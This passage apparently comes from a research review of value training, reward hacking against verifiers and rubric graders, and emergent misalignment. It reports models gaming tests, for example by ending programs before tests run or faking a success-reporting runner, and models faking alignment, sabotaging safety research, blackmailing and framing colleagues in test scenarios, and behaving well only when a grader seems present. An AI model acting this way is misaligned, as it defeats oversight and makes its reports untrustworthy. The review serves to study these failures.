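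Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models again using only cases where neither refused. The beneficial-trait model was still better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11.0 points. But most of that gain came from the seven tests that measure the rewarded traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain was 6.1 points, calculated from the published scores. On two of the tests most relevant to dangerous behaviour, the gain disappeared, with changes of −0.3 points for deception in written reasoning and +0.2 points for scheming.

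These figures may understate the improvement because they leave out good refusals along with evasive ones. Refusing can be the right response when a test invites a model to scheme, but a model that declines a dubious task hasn't shown that it would do the task honestly.

The beneficial-trait model also became more capable, although it had received slightly less standard training. It scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, and 4.7 points higher on GPQA. This is good news for developers who worry that value training reduces ability, but it makes the other gains harder to interpret, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will do better on tests of factual accuracy and medical advice whatever its values are. The rewarded traits include stating assumptions and correcting oneself, which probably help with programming too.

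Another possible explanation is that the training made the model better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests use data from real conversations with OpenAI's models, so their prompts are less likely to look artificial. The beneficial-trait model did better on 14 of the 16, which counts against it behaving well only on obvious tests. But its average gain on those 16 was just 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, or ordinary conversations may leave less room for improvement because they rarely lead to misbehaviour. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

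Other experiments give reason to take test awareness seriously. In one, OpenAI trained a model on documents about an AI that couldn't complete a task without secretly breaking a rule. Some documents described a grader that rewarded success at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and others reversed these preferences. The model's honesty in later tests depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

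Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related result from Anthropic. Researchers trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks, and it learned to cheat. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did worse than the ordinary model only when the researchers added signs that a grader was present. Good habits that a model learns from a grader might also appear only when there are signs of one, though the gains on real conversations in OpenAI's study suggest that the limit was not absolute there.

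The training could also have taught the model to hide its misconduct, so Jagadeesh and colleagues had a monitor look for misconduct in the model's reasoning and actions. They multiplied the share of misconduct that the monitor caught by the share of good conduct that it correctly cleared, so a perfect monitor would score 1. After training, the score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on a test of scheming and from 0.858 to 0.888 on a test of deceptive tool use. The remaining misconduct was therefore no harder to detect, but it was still common on the tool-use test, where the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8%.

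### A rough transfer ratio

The study's averages allow a rough estimate of the transfer ratio. The rewarded traits improved by 20.1 points, or 19.9 excluding refusals.

| Untrained tests | Average gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 tests | 9.1 points | 0.45 |
| The 13 tests outside the rewarded traits, without refusals | 6.1 points | 0.31 |
| The 16 tests from real conversations | 3.6 points | 0.18 |

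Jagadeesh and colleagues don't calculate these ratios, which divide numbers measured on different scales. Each numerator averages tests of very different kinds and difficulty, while the denominator comes from rubrics written for the training traits. The ratios fall within the wide range that researchers have found for mathematics training, but this doesn't show that values and reasoning generalize equally far.

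The model trained without health and science conversations comes closer to a fair comparison. Its gains on the health tests were similar to those of the model trained in all twelve domains, which would put the ratio near 1. But health was only one of the twelve domains, so even the second model had little direct practice. The paper doesn't report the health-only model's scores on these tests, which would better show how much direct training could achieve.

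It is also unclear how much the tests differ from the situations used in training. A test of cheating at programming looks very different from a conversation about medicine, but both may measure a tendency to be honest about failure. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits drive many kinds of conduct. If they are right, good conduct should carry over more easily to new subjects than to situations that call for a trait the training never rewarded.

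Most importantly, value training made up only 5% of one run, a smaller scale than developers use for reasoning. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried only that amount, so their results don't show whether a larger share would do more. They describe the work as an early proof of concept.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and further training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good conduct would persist when they tried to remove it. They began some conversations with an instruction to play a harmful character, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading and overconfident guidance. On five health and mental health tests, this instruction cut the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-trait model's score fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. With a second character, meant to elicit unacceptable replies about mental health, the baseline's score fell by 0.211 and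 the beneficial-trait model's by 0.032.

An instruction to be a careful and helpful medical adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions about what character to play. But all five tests concern health, one of the training domains. The researchers also tried only two harmful characters, and a determined attacker would keep inventing new ones.

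In another experiment, they fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had been through beneficial-trait RL, and the other had not been through any RL. The table shows how much each model's scores fell:

| Test | Loss without prior RL | Loss after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
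| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning made both models worse at medical advice, as intended, but the misconduct spread much less to other subjects in the model that had been trained with beneficial-trait RL.

Jagadeesh and colleagues used a model from before RL as the comparison, so their result can't show that rewarding good traits made the difference. Any long RL run might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change, as they acknowledge. They could have tested this by fine-tuning the compute-matched baseline in the same way.

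Better behaviour at the start doesn't by itself protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the material about AI that models saw during pre-training. Some of the resulting models started out much less misaligned than others, but all became broadly misaligned after narrow harmful fine-tuning. If RL does provide that protection, it could also protect bad traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that developers could lock in a character they don't want, so a mistake in the rewards might become harder to correct.

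### Which values travel together

The spread of good conduct from medicine to programming would make sense if one disposition governed many kinds of behaviour. Scores on OpenAI's alignment tests give this idea only modest support. The correlation between them was weak, averaging 0.107 across 33 tests of 13 models, all made by OpenAI. When the researchers removed the part of each score that general capability could predict, the average fell to 0.063. This is still more than chance would produce, but the drop suggests that a substantial part of the original correlation came from more capable models doing better on many tests.

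EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks both measure reward hacking, but their scores did not correlate strongly. Still, when one test was left out, the main factor shared by the others partly predicted how models ranked on it. The average rank correlation was 0.288, or 0.165 after adjusting for capability.

A weak average could hide strong links between particular values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for such links in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* by training models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and used four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained separate copies with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies without RL. Their main analysis covers the 49 values that had enough data for both methods.

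The researchers tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They then calculated how training on one value had changed a model's support for each of the others. Suppose a model chooses the honest action in 40% of the relevant scenarios, and training it on fairness raises this to 70%. The training has closed half of the remaining gap:

(0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

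If honesty fell to 20% instead, they would divide the loss by the starting level, which gives (0.20 − 0.40) ÷ 0.40 = −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. Predictions based on comparing written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the results. Methods that used a model's internal activity did much better, and the best reached 0.45. One of these methods compares persona vectors, which capture how that activity differs between replies that support a value and replies that oppose it. Methods of this kind could not have scored above about 0.89, because they assign one similarity to each pair of values, even though training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

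So a value's description is a poor guide to what else will change when that value is trained. A developer who rewards truthfulness can't assume the model will also become more open to correction just because the two seem related. Measuring the model's internal activity first would help predict such changes, but with a correlation of 0.45, the predictions would still be unreliable.

Liu and colleagues also found a possible reason why some sets of values are harder to dislodge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted replies that violated those values into its conversations. Models tended to recover better when the values in their set had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). OpenAI's fifteen traits might have held up against harmful prompts for the same reason, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not measure how similarly the model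 represented them.

These results don't apply directly to OpenAI's method, since Liu and colleagues did not use RL. Their scenarios also force a choice between two values, so one value usually gains at the other's expense. Such a test can show which values change together, but not whether a model's conduct has improved overall.

Training a good value can also make a model worse. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic led to sycophancy and substantially more errors, and another in which training on a variety of beneficial values made models more sycophantic. These findings don't contradict OpenAI's, because the values and training methods differ, but they count against the idea that training any good trait also improves the others.

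### Evidence and criticism from outside OpenAI

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the study, and outsiders would struggle to repeat it exactly, since some of the tests are internal. The closest parallel, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on just two categories of safety data, harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer across a representative range of categories, including some that had been filtered out of the training data.

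This is independent evidence that narrow training can improve conduct more widely. However, a model without safety training has a lot of room for improvement, and learning to refuse harmful requests may generalize more easily than learning to be honest under pressure. The researchers also trained models on several constitutions, and found that the models differed significantly in how well their conduct matched what people would expect from their constitutions.

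*SIGMA* (2026) is closer to OpenAI's method because it uses GRPO with rubrics. The model being trained scores each of its own replies against a rubric for that prompt and against a general specification of good conduct, and the algorithm multiplies the two scores. A reply that meets 80% of its rubric but scores zero on the specification gets no reward. The researchers report that broad generalization required both scores. If detailed rubrics alone aren't enough, developers may need to reward general principles as well. However, a model that grades itself may also reinforce flaws it fails to notice.

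None of this shows that rewarding traits works better than other ways of training values. A news report on the study, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models ...*, contrasts OpenAI's method with Anthropic's use of a written constitution and notes that no one has directly compared the two.

Baum and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, arguing that alignment training selects for conditional compliance and cannot instil norms. A model that had learned only to avoid getting caught, the outcome Byrnes warns of, could do well on every test in OpenAI's study. The health-only result is hard to explain if the model learned only which medical falsehoods a grader notices, since that wouldn't help it resist cheating at programming. But it could have learned more generally that graders tend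 to notice dishonesty, which would improve its scores on both subjects without making it honest when no grader is present.

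## How verifiers and model graders hold up under training pressure

A scorer can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail during training. So to find out whether graders are weaker than verifiers, researchers have to train models against each and check the results by an independent standard.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton compared a reward model's scores with those of a second reward model, which served as the standard. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two scores grew predictably as optimization became stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed this growth, but with diminishing gains. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that beyond a certain point, further optimization lowered the second model's score. Many developers now use model graders with rubrics instead. Researchers can compare these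 graders' verdicts with those of stronger models, with answer keys or, in one case, with an exact calculation of the right score.

### One task with two kinds of scorer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, comes closest to a direct comparison. Wang used GRPO to train two small models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In some runs the reward came from the known answers. In others it came from a language model that judged whether each solution was correct but did not see the known answer.

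The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of unseen problems before training. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. To compare the judges fairly, Wang set each one's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Source of the reward | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
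|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 judge, 1 billion parameters | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Known answers | not applicable | not applicable | 32% |

This model didn't measurably improve even with the known answers, so the table shows only how much harm a judge can do. In the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the known answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but no judge produced a detectable gain.

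The answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted an answer in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the best one eventually accepted about half of those it saw. All of these judges are small by current standards.

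### When the grader is wrong and when the rubric is wrong

A grader checking arithmetic can fail only by misjudging whether the answer is right. A grader using a rubric can misapply the rubric, or apply it correctly and still reward a bad answer because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) separates these two failures.

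Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using one language model to grade its answers against a separate rubric for each question. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers counted it as a grader failure when the training grader credited a criterion that all three panel models rejected. To detect failures of the rubric itself, they had the panel compare answers again without it. An answer that wins with the rubric but loses without it has probably benefited from something the rubric omits.

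The researchers used a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they measured how many of each grader's verdicts wrongly marked a criterion as met. Every 25 steps during training, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that the panel unanimously rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Wrong credits as a share of all verdicts, before training | Wrong credits as a share of new credits, during training |
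|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the model's apparent new gains. Some of the rise in the rejection rate may be noise, since a grader that scores inconsistently also gives new credits at random, and these make up a larger share once real progress slows. But the model also got worse on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader in the same way.

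The strong grader reduced exploitation but did not end it, because it made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker grader, only less often. It wrongly credited about a seventh as many criteria. Across both graders, 36% of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic in place of the specific claim. These proportions were almost the same for each grader.

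Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without using the panel, when the model had stopped improving. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more of the rubric the model has absorbed. This measure rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it tracks progress on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

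The omissions mattered. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer might mislead. During training, the model satisfied more of the first kind of criterion (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Its answers grew longer and contained more false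 claims. The researchers did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would prevent the decline, so the explanation rests on a correlation.

Overall quality also dropped less with the stronger graders, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. Yet even the best of the four models won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original version when the panel had no rubric.

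The panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots with the graders, and the researchers trained each model only once. But language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter, original ones is harder to dismiss as bias.

### How quickly training finds a flaw

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which biases a grader has, so it's hard to say when a model began to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by planting a bias themselves. They added 0.5 to a grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which was either particular words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing or self-praise. Only the researchers could see the score without the bonus. They tried each bias with a 4-billion-parameter model on medical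 questions and on instruction following.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, at very different speeds. It began to exploit the bonus for blessings in medical answers at around step 68, but took 460 steps to exploit self-praise in medicine and 478 in instruction following. The researchers trace the difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. Ordinary rewards reinforce a feature that good answers already tend to have, so the model soon produces it often enough to learn to exploit the bonus. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so it spread slowly.

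The two biases that the model never found in training were blessings in instruction following and the special format in medicine. The researchers suspect that it hardly ever produced them in those settings, so it might have found them in a longer run.

Exploiting the bonus made the model worse at its real task. Training without the planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the bias and 23.7 after training with it. A bonus of 0.5 is large, though, because the researchers counted any answer that scored above 0.5 as a success. The experiment shows the effect of training with a seriously flawed grader, but not how many real graders have such a flaw.

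*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Meta that trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the project, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader gave it credit for them. The researchers then trained the grader on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and similar additions and one against answers that are cut off.

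He and colleagues report that the added criteria solved the problem, but they give examples rather than rates. The model's score on their own benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but a language model graded that benchmark too. On IFEval, which a program checks, the score went from 89.9% to 90.0%, though there was little room for improvement. The added criteria worked because people could recognise self-praise as soon as they saw it, and someone would have to notice a subtler trick before writing criteria against it.

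Software may help detect exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for signs of it, without access to the score that excludes the bonus. The agent's best version found the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs and missed by 82 steps in the other. Simpler monitors that read each step's answers separately detected nothing in three of the runs. A single self-praising answer can look harmless, and the pattern becomes clear only when someone compares early answers with late ones.

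### Verifiers also reward wrong answers

Programs that check code usually run only a few tests, and a wrong program can pass them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, after publicly committing to the main predictions. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and a later extension with about 105 tests per exercise. Before training, 15.3% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

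Zhang then trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, rewarding some with the original tests and others with the extra ones. The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward because those tests also rewarded some wrong programs. On unseen exercises, however, they did only 0.20 points worse, and the loss was very unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

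The stricter tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests during training but failed the extra ones, and could confirm that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

The model made the same errors before training, and their share of the rewarded programs did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps for two other small models. One reason is that a verifier gives a wrong program that passes the same reward as a right one, so when both appear among the answers to a problem, the reward does not favor the wrong one. A grader that scores flattery above honesty, by contrast, does favor the worse answer. But in 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed the verifier, every program that passed it failed the extra tests, so those updates reinforced only suspect programs.

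More capable models working on harder tasks may be able to exploit verifiers much more. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks in which an agent uses a computer's command line and a program checks the result. The researchers asked three frontier models to cheat without seeing the checking code. They succeeded in 22% of the tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test. Because the researchers asked for cheating, these figures show how much is possible, and models might discover less of it in ordinary training. But if cheating on a hard task is easier than solving it, a model that cheats will get the reward more often than one that doesn't, and training with the verifier will then reinforce cheating as effectively as training with a bad grader would.

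### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A verifier can also judge every answer correctly and still fail to reward what the developers care about. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where they could measure this failure exactly. They wrote rules that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and the destination of the data. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features determine a decision and score any explanation without error.

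The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with this exact score and with several flawed substitutes. Its true score before training was 0.731.

| What the reward measured | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact quality of the reasons | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| The same, with a language model identifying the cited reasons | 0.865 |
| The same, with 5% random errors in identifying them | 0.821 |
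| The same, with 15% random errors | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |

Of these, the reward in the last row of the table did the most damage. It didn't penalize irrelevant reasons, so the model learned to cite almost everything, in one case eight features when only three mattered. The explanations in the first of these runs scored 0.940 on this flawed measure. A program, not a language model, graded the explanations, and it applied the rule perfectly. But the rule was incomplete in the same way as the medical rubrics, because it rewarded the model for including things and never penalized it for adding too much.

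The reward for correct decisions failed differently. The model nearly always got the decision right, so in 137 of 150 steps all its answers earned the same reward, and it learned nothing in those steps. When the researchers compared pairs of explanations, this reward favoured the better one no more often than chance, which illustrates the worry about motives on a small scale.

The language model, by contrast, did no measurable harm, although the researchers tried only one judge in one run. It had ranked explanations fairly accurately in a test and tended to score them slightly too low. The direction of error seems to matter, because for the same amount of misranking, scorers that gave too much credit did about 2.3 times as much damage as scorers that gave too little. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the padded explanations in ten more training runs, varying the model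 and other settings, and found damage in all ten. But the damage was less than half as large as before, and in three runs it was too small to distinguish from chance. It is therefore clearer that the effect is harmful than how large it is.

A program caused serious harm in this setting and a language model caused none, so verifiers and graders differ only in degree. How well either holds up depends on whether the model being trained can find a bad answer that scores better, or more reliably, than a good one. Mathematics has few such answers because comparing an answer with the known result tells developers nearly everything they want to know about it.

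### How far better graders close the gap

The gap narrows as graders improve. In Wang's arithmetic experiments, the better a judge initially separated right from wrong answers, the less the model tended to fool it by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger grader cut wrongly awarded credits by a factor of about seven. But a developer can't simply choose the grader with the best test score.

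*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) updated older work on reward models by training judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to evaluate short stories. Larger judges generally produced better writing models, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings they trained worse writers than judges that answered at once. In one comparison, the reasoning judge's writer peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The independent standard was a larger model trained to predict readers' votes on Reddit. It also answered at once, which may have favoured judges that did the same, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

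Model graders can also be less accurate when they grade a more capable model's work. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrongly accepted ones by reading them. It ranked the correct program higher about 89% of the time when the programs came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 62% of the time when they were its own. Guessing would give 50%. A second judge, from a different developer, did about as poorly on DeepSeek's programs, so the drop is probably due more to a capable model's mistakes being hard to see than to models overlooking their own. Zhang tested only two judges in this way, on one set of exercises.

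Developers can repair some flaws before or during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's known weaknesses a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges in advance. RubricArmor finds and corrects defects in rubrics before RL begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits random criteria each time it scores a group of answers. This makes it harder for a model to settle on a template that satisfies the list, but it can't add criteria that the rubric is missing.

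Verifiers are still easier to repair than model graders. Zhang could find the weak tests before training by sampling the model's programs, and calculated that fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Code has a specification that better tests can be based on. To repair an incomplete rubric, someone has to notice that answers are getting worse in a way the rubric doesn't mention. Scale AI's panel could do that for medical answers because a capable reader can see when an answer is padded or inaccurate. Making a grader apply the same rubric more accurately will not reveal the problem.

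These experiments graded arithmetic, code, medicine, science, instruction following, stories and explanations of rules, rather than honesty or fairness, so applying their results to values is an inference. The inference is reasonable for methods such as OpenAI's beneficial-trait RL, which also scores replies against a rubric for each conversation. Rubrics for values may contain more prohibitions than the medical rubrics did. OpenAI's example about turmeric, for instance, penalizes invented citations. More prohibitions could reduce the incentive to pad, provided the grader can reliably detect violations. The medical rubrics also included a few safety criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy those by adding a stock disclaimer. A model could similarly satisfy a rubric for humility by expressing doubt, if the rubric rewards doubt whether or not it is warranted.

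## What capability training teaches a model about how to behave

Developers train models on mathematics and programming to make them more capable, but the models also pick up habits of conduct, because GRPO reinforces everything a model did in an attempt the verifier accepts. If a model passed the tests because it tried again after a failure, it becomes more persistent. If it passed after ignoring an instruction or claiming to have checked something it hadn't, it becomes more likely to do those things again.

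The worst case is a task that no honest attempt can complete. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a coding problem with a faulty test. Fourteen produce sensible programs that fail. In another, the model tells the user that the test is wrong. In the last, it ends the program before the test can run, and the verifier counts this as a pass. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, so training discourages the honest report as much as the failed programs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that imperfect rewards and enough optimization can produce reward hacking even in previously well-behaved models.

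Minor training settings can also affect how a model behaves. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026) trained two models on coding tasks with a slight penalty for long answers. The models later explored unfamiliar tasks very little, often stopping after trying one idea, and the researchers suspect the penalty may have contributed.

Explicit value training is usually a small part of the training mix, and it made up 5% of the run that Jagadeesh and colleagues tested. If the other tasks also shape conduct, a model gets far more training in how to behave than that share suggests, and most of it is unplanned. This unplanned training is dangerous when tasks reward misconduct, but it can also help. Reasoning training, for example, tended to remove the misconduct that models had learned from OpenAI's documents about badly behaved AIs.

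### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also behaves worse in other ways. They trained Claude models with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where certain cheats worked. The models knew about the cheats from hints in the prompt or from synthetic document training, which uses generated texts about how an AI behaves. After learning to cheat, the models pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

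According to Yudelson and colleagues, the misconduct was strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests, and three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe the last as the most reliable.

Other researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Jose and Stastny built a small version with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used GRPO to train it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, with a prompt that described two ways to cheat. They then combined ten measures into a score for wider misconduct. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that detects misaligned AI. In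 another, it could invent a legal violation by a human colleague so that the company would expand its AI trading programme.

The misconduct score rose as the model began to cheat. It stayed low in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and when the researchers patched the environment so that the cheats no longer worked. Training lasted only 24 steps, so even a small amount of capability training can affect conduct. By the end, the cheating models cheated almost every time, so there was little more for them to learn from GRPO.

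Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found a weaker effect in a larger replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models from the open Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families at the UK AI Security Institute. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings. In the runs with the most serious misconduct, the models misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of cases, averaged over six tests. When the models learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead, only the Olmo models went on to cheat. They misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases on average, with much of the misconduct coming from the test about framing a colleague, which one model failed 65% of the time.

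Yudelson and colleagues trained Kimi K2.5 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model in a wider variety of coding environments, and both discovered cheats without being given hints or documents. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When it couldn't overwrite the tests, it learned to replace the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before this training.

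| Study | Models | How the models learned about cheats | Wider misconduct after learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Hints or synthetic documents | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Hints | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints or synthetic documents | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and colleagues | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Their own exploration | Almost none |

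The choice of model probably explains some of the variation, since GPT-OSS showed little wider misconduct in most runs. But supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make GPT-OSS broadly misaligned, as it did Kimi. Yudelson and colleagues suggest that synthetic documents may lead a model to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, while a model trained without them may learn only a collection of tricks. Published results may also overstate how often RL produces wider misconduct, because a reader of their post reported that several unpublished attempts to produce it had failed.

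A model that has learned a collection of tricks is less alarming than one with a malicious character. But if misconduct learned through RL often stays close to the tasks where it was rewarded, good conduct might too, which weakens the argument that good conduct should spread because misconduct does.

### Why permission changes the lesson

Researchers use the term "inoculation prompting" for giving a model permission to cheat. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its score for wider misconduct stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

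The usual explanation is that the effect of rewarding cheating depends on what the cheating implies about the model. When a prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, a model that cheats is behaving like someone who breaks rules. If a model's persona shapes how it behaves, rewarding that cheating may strengthen a whole character that also lies and schemes. But when the prompt permits cheating, an obedient model would cheat too, so the reward doesn't necessarily favour a rule-breaker. Similarly, a security tester hired to break into a company's offices practises the same skills as a burglar without becoming more willing to steal.

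If this explanation is right, forbidding the cheating should make the wider misconduct worse. Yudelson and colleagues tested this by warning their models that reward hacking was profoundly unsafe and that they must never consider it. The models briefly cheated less, then returned to it without mentioning the warning in the reasoning that the researchers read. They showed almost no additional misconduct elsewhere. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although models that had stopped paying attention to the warning may not have learned anything from defying it.

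The evidence on whether permission works is also mixed. Golechha and colleagues compared six versions of the prompt, with one training run for each, and found no clear benefit from permission. Jose and Stastny, who ran each condition five times, did find a benefit. Their unprotected models also became much more misaligned than most of Golechha and colleagues' models, so there was more misconduct to prevent.

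Jose and Stastny then tested whether developers could give the permission in advance. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without documents or permission.

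Some of that difference existed before RL, because the documents alone made the model do worse on the blackmail test. But the models trained on documents still did worse when the researchers left that test out. In another case, documents could also shape what RL taught. The researchers used documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. The original model didn't connect the two, but after training on these documents and then learning to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions.

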